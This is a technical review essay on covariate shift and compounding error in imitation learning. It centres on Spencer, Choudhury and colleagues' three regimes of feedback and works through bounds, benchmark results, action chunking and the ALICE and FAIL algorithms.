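# Sanjiban Choudhury on covariate shift and the three regimes of feedback in imitation learning

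## Why an imitator drifts away from its teacher

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, drones and robot arms, partly because it is easier to find a good driver than to define good driving. A long-standing problem is that a machine can predict the expert's choices almost perfectly on recorded data and still do badly once it acts on its own.

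Sanjiban Choudhury, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell and a researcher at the self-driving company Aurora, has worked on this difficulty. In 2020, Choudhury and Venkatraman gave an invited talk on it at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on AI for autonomous driving. A paper followed the next year, with Jonathan Spencer as first author and Brian Ziebart and J. Andrew Bagnell also joining as co-authors. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that how much help a learner needs beyond the recordings depends on which of three regimes the task falls into.

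At each step the machine is in a state, which captures everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, and takes an action. A policy is a rule that maps what the machine observes to an action. The learner's policy is π and the expert's is π*. One run of the task lasts T decisions, where T is the horizon. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the average total cost of a run under policy π. The learner is not given these costs, only the expert's recorded states and actions. The simplest way to use them is behavior cloning (BC), which trains π by ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded action. The usual check is the error rate ε on held-out recordings, which is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's *on the expert's states*.

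### The latching effect

In the course slides *Learning by Cheating*, Bagnell shows how uninformative that check can be. A self-driving car must decide, many times a second, whether to carry out a lane change. Its inputs include the distance to the exit, the level of congestion, whether a disabled vehicle is on the shoulder, and the car's own previous decision. Engineers record humans changing lanes, train a classifier on the recordings and find that it is right 99% of the time. On the road, the car does what Bagnell calls "belligerent lane changing", starting a lane change and never aborting it, whatever the other cars do.

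The classifier scores well but drives badly because it has learned to repeat the previous decision. A human's decisions in such a recording run no, no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, so this rule is wrong only at the switch. In a recording of a hundred decisions with one switch, it is right about 99% of the time. During training, the previous decision in the input was the human's, and the human had good reasons for it. On the road, that input is the classifier's own last decision, so after one yes it keeps answering yes regardless of the traffic.

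Bagnell and the 2021 paper both call this latching. It is an extreme case of covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Here the learner's own actions cause the shift, by leading it to states different from those the expert visited. Spencer and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, an action changes the world and therefore the next input. A car that steers slightly wrong, for example, is soon near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. In the second, the previous action is itself one of the inputs, as in the lane change, so a single wrong decision is enough to cause the shift.

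Driving researchers had described latching well before 2021. Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005), in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, trained a 50-centimetre truck to steer from two cameras. In a passage that Bagnell's slides reproduce, they warned against giving the network several successive frames. Because the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle so well, they predicted that the network would learn to continue the turn and the robot "would simply turn in circles". Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, had 30 million examples of real driving at Waymo, about 60 days' worth, and described the same problem. A network that is given its past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, and so never stop. Their crude but sensible remedy was to delete the past motion from half of the training examples, which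 forces the network to use other cues.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to measure what they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the clone links low speed with not accelerating and has trouble setting off again. They attributed a failed run to this problem if the car stayed still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours towards 100.

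Removing the past from the input is often not an option, because a single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. Spencer and colleagues add that a controller often needs its past actions to behave smoothly.

### The learner pays on its own states

A short identity, the performance difference lemma, shows exactly which errors matter. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the run. The price of a wrong action is then Q*(s, π(s)) − Q*(s, π*(s)), the extra cost of the learner's choice over the expert's when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The lemma states:

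J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E[ Q*(s, π(s)) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ]

The learner's total extra cost is the sum of the extra costs of its actions at steps t = 1, …, T. The cost at each step is averaged over the states that *the learner* visits at that step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the proof in a few lines in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The proof hands control from the learner to the expert one step at a time. It first compares a run in which the learner makes all T decisions with one in which the expert makes the last. The two runs differ in one decision, taken in a state the learner reached. It then compares that second run with one in which the expert makes the last two decisions, and so on. After T comparisons the expert makes every decision, and the differences add up to J(π) − J(π*).

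Suppose no single wrong action adds more than u to the total cost, a bound known as recoverability, and the learner errs at rate ε *on its own states*. The lemma then gives an extra cost of at most uTε, which grows linearly with the task length T. Behavior cloning has no such guarantee, because its ε is measured on the expert's states, and the lemma requires the error rate on the learner's.

What can one conclude from an error rate on the expert's states? Ross and colleagues give the answer, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

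J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The learner stays on the expert's path until its first slip, so the recorded error rate ε applies until then, and the chance of a slip somewhere in the run is at most Tε. Nothing is known about the learner's behavior after the slip, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at every step, or at most T in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper gives this bound with a different subscript. It measures ε on the learner's states and calls it "on-policy" error, while Ross and colleagues, whom the theorem cites, measure it on the expert's states. The subscript is evidently a slip. When Spencer and colleagues use T²ε later, in their Theorem 3, they measure ε on the expert's demonstrations. The inequality in Theorem 1 is still true as printed, since u can never exceed T, but it is only a weaker form of uTε and has no bearing on behavior cloning.

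Two learners with the same error rate on the recordings can differ in expected penalty by a factor of almost fifty, depending on whether they recover from mistakes. In a run of T = 100 decisions with an error rate of ε = 0.001, if each mistake adds a penalty of 1 and the learner returns to the expert's path at the next step, the expected extra penalty is Tε = 0.1. If the learner never recovers from its first mistake, it incurs a penalty of 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected penalty of about 4.9. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) use the simpler sum εT(T − 1)/2 in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell, and get 4.95.

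The average extra cost of 4.9 is also a little misleading, because hardly any run has that cost. About nine runs in ten contain no slip and have no extra cost, while the rest have an extra cost of about 51 each. A team that tested such a policy a few times could easily see only good runs. The average also rises with the length of the run. At T = 200 it is 0.2 when slips are repaired, twice as much as before, and 18.8 when they are not, nearly four times as much.

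The bound gives T²ε = 10, roughly double the 4.9, because it counts every mistake as adding cost for a full 100 steps. Some tasks do reach this bound. The error rate is an average over the run, so a learner that errs 10% of the time at the first decision and never afterwards also has ε = 0.001. If the learner can't recover from that first mistake, one run in ten has a cost of 100, and the average cost is 10. Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, citing an example whose cost formula has this form.

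### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Nobody in this literature disputes the feedback loop, but researchers disagree about why the learner comes to rely on its previous action, and therefore about how to correct it.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, blame a mistake about causes. Picture two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, the other only the windshield. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network that sees it learns to brake when the light is on. It has taken an effect of braking for the cause. Both networks score well on the recordings, and only the one with *less* information can drive. The authors call this causal misidentification. In ordinary supervised learning the mistake is harmless, since the light and the braking go together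 in the test data as well. Once the network controls the brake, they no longer do.

To test this, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in two standard control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. They kept the network design and demonstrations the same. With the extra input, the clones needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed outright. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse. They also reprint driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V, where a network with access to the car's past path predicted the expert better but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

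In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect a "copycat problem" when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can recover past actions from its inputs. They trained clones on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well the past nine actions alone predicted the next one. The clones were more predictable than their experts in all six tasks. On the Humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. Some clones in the Half-Cheetah running task never started to move.

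Spencer and colleagues agree that the symptoms occur but reject the causal explanation. In the textbook sense they use, a confounder makes the expert's action in an *observed* state differ from what it would be if an experimenter had *put* the expert in that state. De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as their confounder, but both are in the recordings. With every variable observed, unlimited data, and demonstrations that cover all states, behavior cloning recovers the expert's rule. So the errors must come from finite data or from a misspecified learner, meaning one whose range of policies does not include the expert's. The remaining error is then concentrated in the wrong places, as the lane-change classifier's 1% error is at the switch. According to the 2020 talk, there was no causal confounding in the model or the experiments, so it "cannot explain the empirical observations".

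They also concede that behavior cloning can fail even with infinite data if the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe (a true confounder).

Spencer and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow point about confounding, and some of the 2019 results support them. De Haan and colleagues also tested two methods that don't model causes. DAgger queries the expert about states the learner has reached, and GAIL lets the learner practice in the environment until its behavior resembles the expert's. Given enough queries, DAgger overcame the extra input on both control tasks, and on Hopper the extra input made no significant difference to GAIL. Both methods train on the learner's own states, so these results are what one would expect if covariate shift is the problem.

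But the causal approach earned something as well. The remedy of de Haan and colleagues trains one network to act under every hypothesis about which inputs matter, then tries hypotheses out to find the right one. On Hopper this took tens of practice runs where GAIL took about 1,500. Spencer and colleagues object that the remedy needs an expert on call, which is only half true: one version does, and the other needs just the total reward of each run. (Rewards are, admittedly, something an imitation learner usually lacks.)

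The requirement that demonstrations cover all states also matters more than its brief mention suggests. In the MountainCar recordings, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two actual causes shared 0.71 and 0.38. A learner cannot tell from such figures which input to rely on. It needs examples in which the inputs predict different actions, and a competent expert produces few of them.

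Later work has not settled the matter. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes the 2019 setting as one where the expert's inputs are fully observed but it is unknown which of them cause its actions. This description agrees with the main premise of Spencer and colleagues, but the survey still uses the name "causal confusion", which suggests that the disagreement is partly about terminology.

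Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of fresh demonstrations from a scripted expert, so the policies could neither run out of data nor memorise it. Policies that saw a history of past states fitted the demonstrations better than policies that saw only the present one, but performed worse. One possible explanation is causal confusion, the subject of the 2019 paper Levine co-authored. Another is that a larger input leaves more room for distribution shift. Park and Levine list both and say they have no conclusive answer.

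Their result rules out scarce data as the whole explanation, but misspecification and poor coverage remain possible explanations. Poor coverage is a serious candidate because Park and Levine deliberately scripted demonstrations that keep to very narrow paths, as human ones do. Codevilla and colleagues found that their cars stalled more often when trained on more data, but this need not count against Spencer and colleagues either. The expert in that simulator used exact knowledge of the map and the other vehicles, while the clone had a camera image, its speed and a turn instruction. This is close to the hidden-information case that Spencer and colleagues had conceded.

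How far a learner drifts from the expert depends on whether it can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visited every state the learner will reach. If the learner can represent the policy, more data drives ε towards zero, and T²ε with it. Spencer and colleagues call this the Easy regime. If it cannot, some error will always remain, and the expert's coverage determines the regime. In the Goldilocks regime, the expert visited every state the learner will reach, even if only rarely, so the recordings already contain the right action for each one. In the Hard regime, the learner will eventually reach a state that the recordings do not cover.

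## The Easy regime: when copying demonstrations is enough

An expert is realizable when its policy π* belongs to Π, the set of policies the learner can represent. A network that receives only images of the road ahead cannot reproduce the behavior of a driver who also checks the mirrors, so that driver is not realizable for it. With a realizable expert and unlimited demonstrations, the learner's error ε falls to zero, so it makes no initial mistake that could compound.

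Spencer and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a policy class broad enough to contain the expert. Their analysis assumes infinite data, so it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### Are the standard benchmarks too easy?

Spencer and colleagues suspected that the control tasks researchers use to compare imitation methods all fall in this regime. To check, they trained an expert on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), recorded 25 of its runs and trained a clone on them. They averaged the results over seven random seeds. For the three small tasks with discrete actions, the clone was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. For the simulated robots, it had two hidden layers of 512 units and was trained for 20 million optimization steps. A second clone also received the previous action, the input that causes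 latching. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 | – |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 | 4338 ± 792 |
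| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |

(For HalfCheetah, the paper's appendix, which is the source of the last column, has slightly different figures for the expert and the plain clone: 4515 and 4388.)

The plain clones did well, though Spencer and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they put them within the expert's margin "in nearly every case". On Hopper and Walker2d, the clone's average is just outside the expert's spread, but only 8% and 3% lower. On Ant, the clone is 20% worse but still falls within the margin because the expert's own scores vary so much. The scores are also indirect evidence of realizability, since they measure reward rather than error rate.

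The last column fits the claim less well. Adding the previous action as an input lowered the clone's score by 17% on Walker2d and 13% on Ant. The extra input cannot make the expert unrealizable, because the network can ignore it. These tasks are therefore still Easy by definition, and the drop should disappear with enough data, but it remained with 25 demonstrations. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' view that latching comes from finite data, but is hard to reconcile with their remark that cloning "leaves no room for improvement" on these benchmarks. However, the drops are smaller than the spread of the scores, so they are only suggestive.

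Their main conclusion holds despite this. If a plain clone nearly matches the expert, a method designed to prevent compounding error has almost no room to improve on it, and the benchmark cannot show whether the method works. They point out that in many papers' own published comparisons, plain cloning beats the more sophisticated methods.

Other papers had found cloning weak on the same tasks, which Spencer and colleagues blame on the training. When they repeated some of those experiments with stronger optimization and different networks, the clones performed reasonably. A network that is too small or badly trained keeps making errthat more demonstrations will not remove, so the earlier teams had in effect created a misspecified learner by accident. Spencer and colleagues cite the copycat experiments of Wen and colleagues as support. The plain clone was weak in those experiments, but a version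 of the proposed method without its adversarial component came close to DAgger in many of the tests, and that version amounts to cloning with a better-designed network.

Choudhury and his co-authors ask for benchmarks with a repeatable environment, in which all researchers use the same well-tuned expert or the same fixed demonstrations. Success should be measured by how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself visits. The difficulty should be adjustable, so that the learner cannot fully represent the expert but the expert's demonstrations still cover the states that matter. They warn against creating difficulty by hiding information, which can make a task impossible even for DAgger. A new method's score should fall between those of carefully optimized cloning and carefully optimized DAgger, which are more informative limits than a random policy and the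 expert.

Later experiments have met these requirements only in part. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, again used Walker2d, along with an Atari game, but they deliberately gave the clone the same network design as the expert, which guarantees realizability, the opposite of the fourth requirement. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, included a difficult tool-hanging task from the robomimic benchmark. Plain cloning has plenty of room to improve on that task, but they measured task success, not disagreement with the expert.

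### How much data is enough?

Foster and colleagues supply the finite-data analysis that the 2021 paper left out. They study cloning with the log loss, which charges the learner log(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability that its policy gave to that action. Suppose the expert is realizable and deterministic, Π contains |Π| policies, and the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

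J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. If the total cost has a fixed ceiling, as when a run either succeeds or fails, longer runs need no more demonstrations. If each step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T, rather than with T² as in the older analysis. Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of demonstrations needed for a given extra cost, instead of quadrupling it.

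Avoiding the quadratic penalty also depends on |Π|, which measures how many policies the data must rule out. If the same network makes every decision, as in nearly all practical systems, log|Π| need not grow with the run length T. But training a separate policy for every step makes log|Π| grow in proportion to T, and the quadratic penalty returns.

The proof avoids covariate shift by counting runs that contain a disagreement instead of counting individual disagreements. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. So the probability q that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same on the expert's states as on the learner's, and the demonstrations are a fair test of it. A run with no disagreement has no extra cost, and a run with any disagreement has at most R, so the average extra cost is at most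 Rq. Each demonstration tests a whole run, so q shrinks like log|Π|/n regardless of the run's length.

The T²ε bound is still correct, and for a given ε some tasks still reach it, but the size of ε changes. Suppose each step costs at most 1, so that R = T. If each bad run contains a single error on the expert's path, then ε = q/T and T²ε = Tq. If the learner is wrong at every step of a bad run, then ε = q, but the cost is still at most Tq, well below T²ε. The older analysis combined the largest ε with the worst arrangement of errors, and a realizable learner cannot have both.

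Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that queries the expert throughout training, can guarantee an extra cost below order T/n on all problems of this kind. This holds even when a single mistake adds at most 1 to the cost. The result strongly supports the idea of an Easy regime, because without further assumptions about the policy class, an interactive expert does not make the extra cost grow more slowly with the horizon.

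Their guarantee is weaker for experts whose actions can vary in the same state. The error then shrinks like 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² again, whether or not the learner can query the expert. This matters for human demonstrators, who rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

In their experiments, they varied the length of the Walker2d task from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The clone's shortfall hardly changed with length, and on the Atari game it shrank slightly. But it grew on a task in which a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets. They attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complex network for longer sequences.

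### Continuous actions

The guarantee relies on the learner matching the expert *exactly* on most runs, which is possible when the choice is between braking and accelerating but not when the action is a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which a learner can estimate a function on an interval to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still have a 100% error rate, because it is always off by a tiny amount. For continuous actions, ε has to mean the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and under that definition the results are much worse.

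They consider systems that seem forgiving. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, they construct a family of problems in which the learner can get its average error on the expert's states down to about εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as n grows, while its expected extra cost when it acts is at least a constant times

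min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

Here L and M limit how steep the learner's policy can be and how sharply it can bend. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200. The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy. The policy may include random noise if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

The construction uses two possible worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and near the origin the expert's runs only ever use the second. On that axis the two worlds respond in the same way and the two experts act in the same way, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in. Now suppose something pushes the learner slightly along the first axis. If it has copied the expert faithfully on the second axis, each step multiplies the displacement by

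1 + μ + a in world 1, and −(1 − μ/4) + a in world 2

where μ is a fixed number between 0 and ½, and a is the learner's own reaction to being displaced. The two multipliers differ by more than 2 whatever a is, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. In at least one world the displacement grows exponentially. Doing nothing at all would be safe in both worlds, but it would mean not imitating the expert. In world 1, copying the expert cancels the link between the two axes that had kept the system stable.

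The push comes from an ordinary learning error. Half the runs start in another region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate from n samples. The expert's action there brings the state exactly to the origin, while the learner's action leaves it off by about εₙ along the first axis.

Realizability does not help, because the result also covers learners that choose only among the possible experts' own policies, where the right policy is in the class but the data do not identify it. With infinite data the learner would know the curved function exactly and would never be pushed, so the statement of Spencer and colleagues holds in the limit they consider. But approaching that limit can take a very large number of demonstrations. In a version of the problem where εₙ = 1/n, keeping the extra cost small takes at least 130 times as many demonstrations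 for every 100 steps added to the task.

This exposes a gap in the three-regime scheme, where the expert's coverage matters only once realizability has failed. Here the expert is realizable, and the problem arises because it never visits the displaced states. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough. But they also prove that if the system is unstable without the expert's control, no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case from the expert's demonstrations alone.

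They also ran the stable construction as a simulation. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when run. Random actions did better than any learned policy because the system settles by itself. Spencer and colleagues had wanted a repeatable task on which plain cloning clearly fails, and this is one. But the task is artificial, and its difficulty comes from missing coverage rather than a misspecified learner.

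### Acting in chunks

One remedy, action chunking, was already common in robotics. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before observing the state again. Engineers usually justify this as a way to plan further ahead or cope with slow networks. Zhang and colleagues show that it can also stop errors from compounding.

In the two-world example, the learner does damage by reacting to its displacement at every step. During a chunk it does not react, so a system that is stable by itself has time to shrink the displacement. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the learner's error over a whole run is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute each one in full. Predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no such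 protection. In the tool-hanging task, with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate.

The proof assumes that a stabilizing policy would produce the learned chunks in some model of the system, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. The real system must also be stable on its own. Many robot arms are, because a fast low-level controller tracks the commanded positions. The simulated HalfCheetah is not, and chunking performed very badly on it.

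For such systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions, record the action the expert *intended*, and mix these runs with clean ones. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. For smooth systems that the expert stabilizes, this reduces the error's growth from exponential to at most linear in T. It also clearly improved cloning on HalfCheetah, one of the tasks Spencer and colleagues counted as solved. The advice to collect as much data as possible therefore needs qualifying, because a modest number of disturbed runs can be more useful than many perfect ones.

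### When the policy class is slightly too narrow

A real learner's policy class rarely contains the expert's exact policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much error results when the class contains only a close approximation. Their main example is a language model, an imitator whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the *whole runs* the policies produce, which is zero when two policies generate the same runs with the same probabilities.

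Ideally, a learner with unlimited data would get about as close to the expert as the best policy in its class. With the log loss it can be about T times as far away, so the horizon penalty that Foster and colleagues had removed returns when realizability fails. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this penalty. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator stays within a constant factor of the best policy, but it must compare every pair of candidate policies over entire runs, which is impractical for large classes.

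Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can incur the factor of T, although their example involves an extremely small mismatch between the expert and the class. For a simple family of sequence models, they also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or to anything that grows much more slowly than every power of T. This does not rule out a factor such as √T. When there are only two tokens, they can divide the factor by any fixed number K by learning the sequence in blocks of K tokens, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

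These results are easy to misread because ε means different things in different papers. Foster and colleagues warn that there are "various incomparable notions of misspecification error", and that the choice affects how the bound depends on the horizon. If ε is the best policy's error rate per step, as in the 2021 paper, their bound for ordinary classification contains a term RTε, which cannot be improved in general. If ε is a sufficiently strict distance between whole runs, the term for log-loss cloning is only Rε. The second term has no factor of T, but its ε may be T times larger, because a policy that errs on one step in a thousand can go wrong in one in ten runs of 100 steps. Similarly, the ρ-estimator guarantees a policy whose distance from the expert is within a constant factor of the best in the class, but over a long run even the best policy may be far from the expert. The guarantee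 is therefore consistent with the claim of Spencer and colleagues that a misspecified learner may need more than recordings.

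## The Goldilocks regime: when demonstrations and a simulator are enough

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, but the expert visited every state the learner will reach. How much the learner's remaining mistakes can hurt its performance depends on how often the expert visited those states.

Let ρ_π(s) be the share of time policy π spends in state s. The density ratio ρ_π(s)/ρ_π*(s) is how many times as often the learner π visits s as the expert π*, and C is its largest value over all states. C is finite in the Goldilocks regime and infinite in the Hard regime. Spencer and colleagues chose the name "Goldilocks" because they suspect this regime is a "just right" model of the compounding errors engineers see in practice.

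A finite C limits how badly cloning can do. By the performance difference lemma, the learner's extra cost is at most Tu times its error rate on its own states, where u is the most that one wrong action can add. Write err(s) for the chance of a wrong action in state s. The density ratio converts an average over the learner's states into an average over the expert's:

Σ ρ_π(s) err(s) = Σ ρ_π*(s) · [ρ_π(s)/ρ_π*(s)] · err(s) ≤ C · Σ ρ_π*(s) err(s) = Cε

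Here ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which is the one that cloning minimizes. The T²ε bound still holds too, so the smaller of the two applies:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

If T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 20, then TCuε is 2 and T²ε is 10, so the extra cost is at most 2. Once C exceeds T/u, which is 100 here, the expert's coverage is too poor to improve on the T²ε bound.

### Reweighting the recordings

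Spencer and colleagues want to do better than this without asking the expert for anything more. They propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of algorithms that combine stored demonstrations with a simulator. In its simplest form, ALICE runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how the states the policy visits differ from the expert's. It then gives more weight to demonstrations from states that the policy visits more often than the expert did, retrains the policy, and repeats.

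The repetition is necessary because the weights and the policy depend on each other. For their proofs, Spencer and colleagues avoid this circularity by training a separate policy for each time step. When training reaches step t, the policies for the earlier steps already determine which states the learner will meet. For practical use, they train a single policy over many rounds and add each round's losses to those of earlier rounds, as DAgger does with its data.

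A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose at some step the expert is at the lane centre 99% of the time and at the edge 1%. Because of its earlier decisions, the learner is at the centre 80% of the time and at the edge 20%. The density ratio is therefore 20 at the edge and about 0.81 at the centre. The learner can choose between two policies for this step. Policy A errs half the time at the edge and never at the centre, while policy B errs 2% of the time at the centre and never at the edge.

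| | Error on the expert's states | Error on the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Policy B | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 |

Cloning picks A, which looks four times better on the recordings. With the weights, each example from the edge counts 20 times and each one from the centre 0.81 times. This gives the errors in the right-hand column, so training picks B.

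For this version, ALICE-Cov, the guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tu(ε + γ)

where γ is the average error in the estimated density ratios. With u = 1 and exact ratios this is Tε, against TCε for cloning, which makes ALICE look C times better. But the two bounds use different ε. Cloning's is the error on the expert's states, 0.005 in the example, while ALICE's is the weighted error, 0.016. Over 100 such steps the bounds are 10 for cloning and 1.6 for ALICE, so the improvement is about sixfold, not twentyfold. Putting cloning's 0.005 into ALICE's formula would give 0.5, which neither policy achieves. If A were the only policy available, ALICE's ε would be 0.10, its bound would also be 10, and the simulator would have gained nothing. Reweighting helps only when the learner can move its mistakes to places where it spends less time.

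The γ term is demanding, because it must be about as small as ε for the bound to be useful. Giving every example a weight of 1, as cloning does, produces an average error of 0.38 in the lane example. (That is the average *absolute* error. The theorem as printed averages the signed error, which would be zero here and would wrongly extend the guarantee to plain cloning.)

The ratios are also hardest to estimate accurately where they matter most. Of the 1,000 recorded states in the example, about 10 are at the edge, and after reweighting those 10 carry a fifth of the total weight. Spencer and colleagues therefore raise the estimated ratio to a power α between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards 1. If α is too small, this undoes the correction, and in the example training goes back to policy A once α falls below about 0.43. They tune α by validation but do not say which measure they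 use. Ordinary error on held-out recordings would be a poor choice, since it favours plain cloning.

### Judging actions by where they lead

Reweighting counts all wrong actions equally, whether they are harmless or harmful, so u remains in its bound. ALICE's second loss is based on the states that actions lead to. It comes from FAIL (Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning), an algorithm that Sun, Vemula and colleagues designed in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) for a learner that can see the expert's states but not the expert's actions.

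FAIL trains one policy per time step, in order. At each step the learner runs the policies it already has, tries random actions and records the next states. A discriminator then looks for the function of the state whose average differs most between the learner's next states and the expert's, and training adjusts the policy to shrink that difference. If the discriminator's functions include the expert's expected future cost, a small difference means the learner's next states are about as good as the expert's, even if the learner took different actions to reach them. Sun and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate policies and functions, and does not depend on the number of distinct observations.

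The bound for this loss contains no density ratio. Spencer and colleagues instead assume one-step recoverability, which means that whatever mix of states the learner is in, some policy can bring its next states within ε of the expert's. A car that can get from the edge back to the centre in one decision meets this condition. If the car needs several decisions, the guarantee weakens to T²ε. Spencer and colleagues concede that the condition is often very strong. Sun and colleagues had assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy, so their original guarantee belongs to the Easy regime.

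ALICE's third loss combines the two ideas. For each recorded expert state, it compares where the learner's action leads with where the expert's action leads, and weights the comparison by the density ratio.

| Loss | Extra cost is at most | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted classification (ALICE-Cov) | Tu(ε + γ) | Accurate density ratios |
| Next-state matching (FAIL) | 2T(ε + ε_be) | One-step recoverability and a rich enough discriminator |
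| Both (ALICE-Cov-FAIL) | T(ε + uγ) | Accurate density ratios and a form of recoverability |

The inherent Bellman error, ε_be, is zero if averaging any of the discriminator's functions over the expert's next step gives another function in the same set. The three losses can't be ranked by their formulas, because ε is a weighted error rate in the top row and a difference between next states in the other two. Spencer and colleagues call the combined loss "doubly robust". In statistics, the term usually means that an estimator remains valid if either one of its two component estimates is wrong, but this bound still needs accurate density ratios.

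Whether ALICE works in practice is an open question. The 2021 paper reports scores only for cloning, and refers readers to Sun and colleagues for experiments with FAIL. Cloning left little to correct on the paper's benchmarks. An engineer also cannot check before training whether a task is in the Goldilocks regime, because C depends on the states the trained policy visits.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

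Bagnell kept the three regimes in his later course slides but changed the remedy for this one, in which the learner is misspecified and expert coverage is full. There he recommends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a simulator and does not mention ALICE.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert does better than the learner, trains the learner to do well on that reward, and repeats. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, write this as a game between a policy and a reward function r, where J(π, r) is the total reward of a run:

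min over π, max over r, of J(π*, r) − J(π, r)

In the lane example, a reward that penalizes being at the edge separates the learner from the expert, since the learner is there 20% of the time and the expert 1%. The learner practises in the simulator until it spends less time at the edge, and the next reward function targets the difference that is now largest. When no reward in the set separates them, the learner does as well as the expert under the true reward, provided the true reward is in the set. The maximum-entropy version selects the most random policy among those that match the expert. GAIL belongs to the same family of methods.

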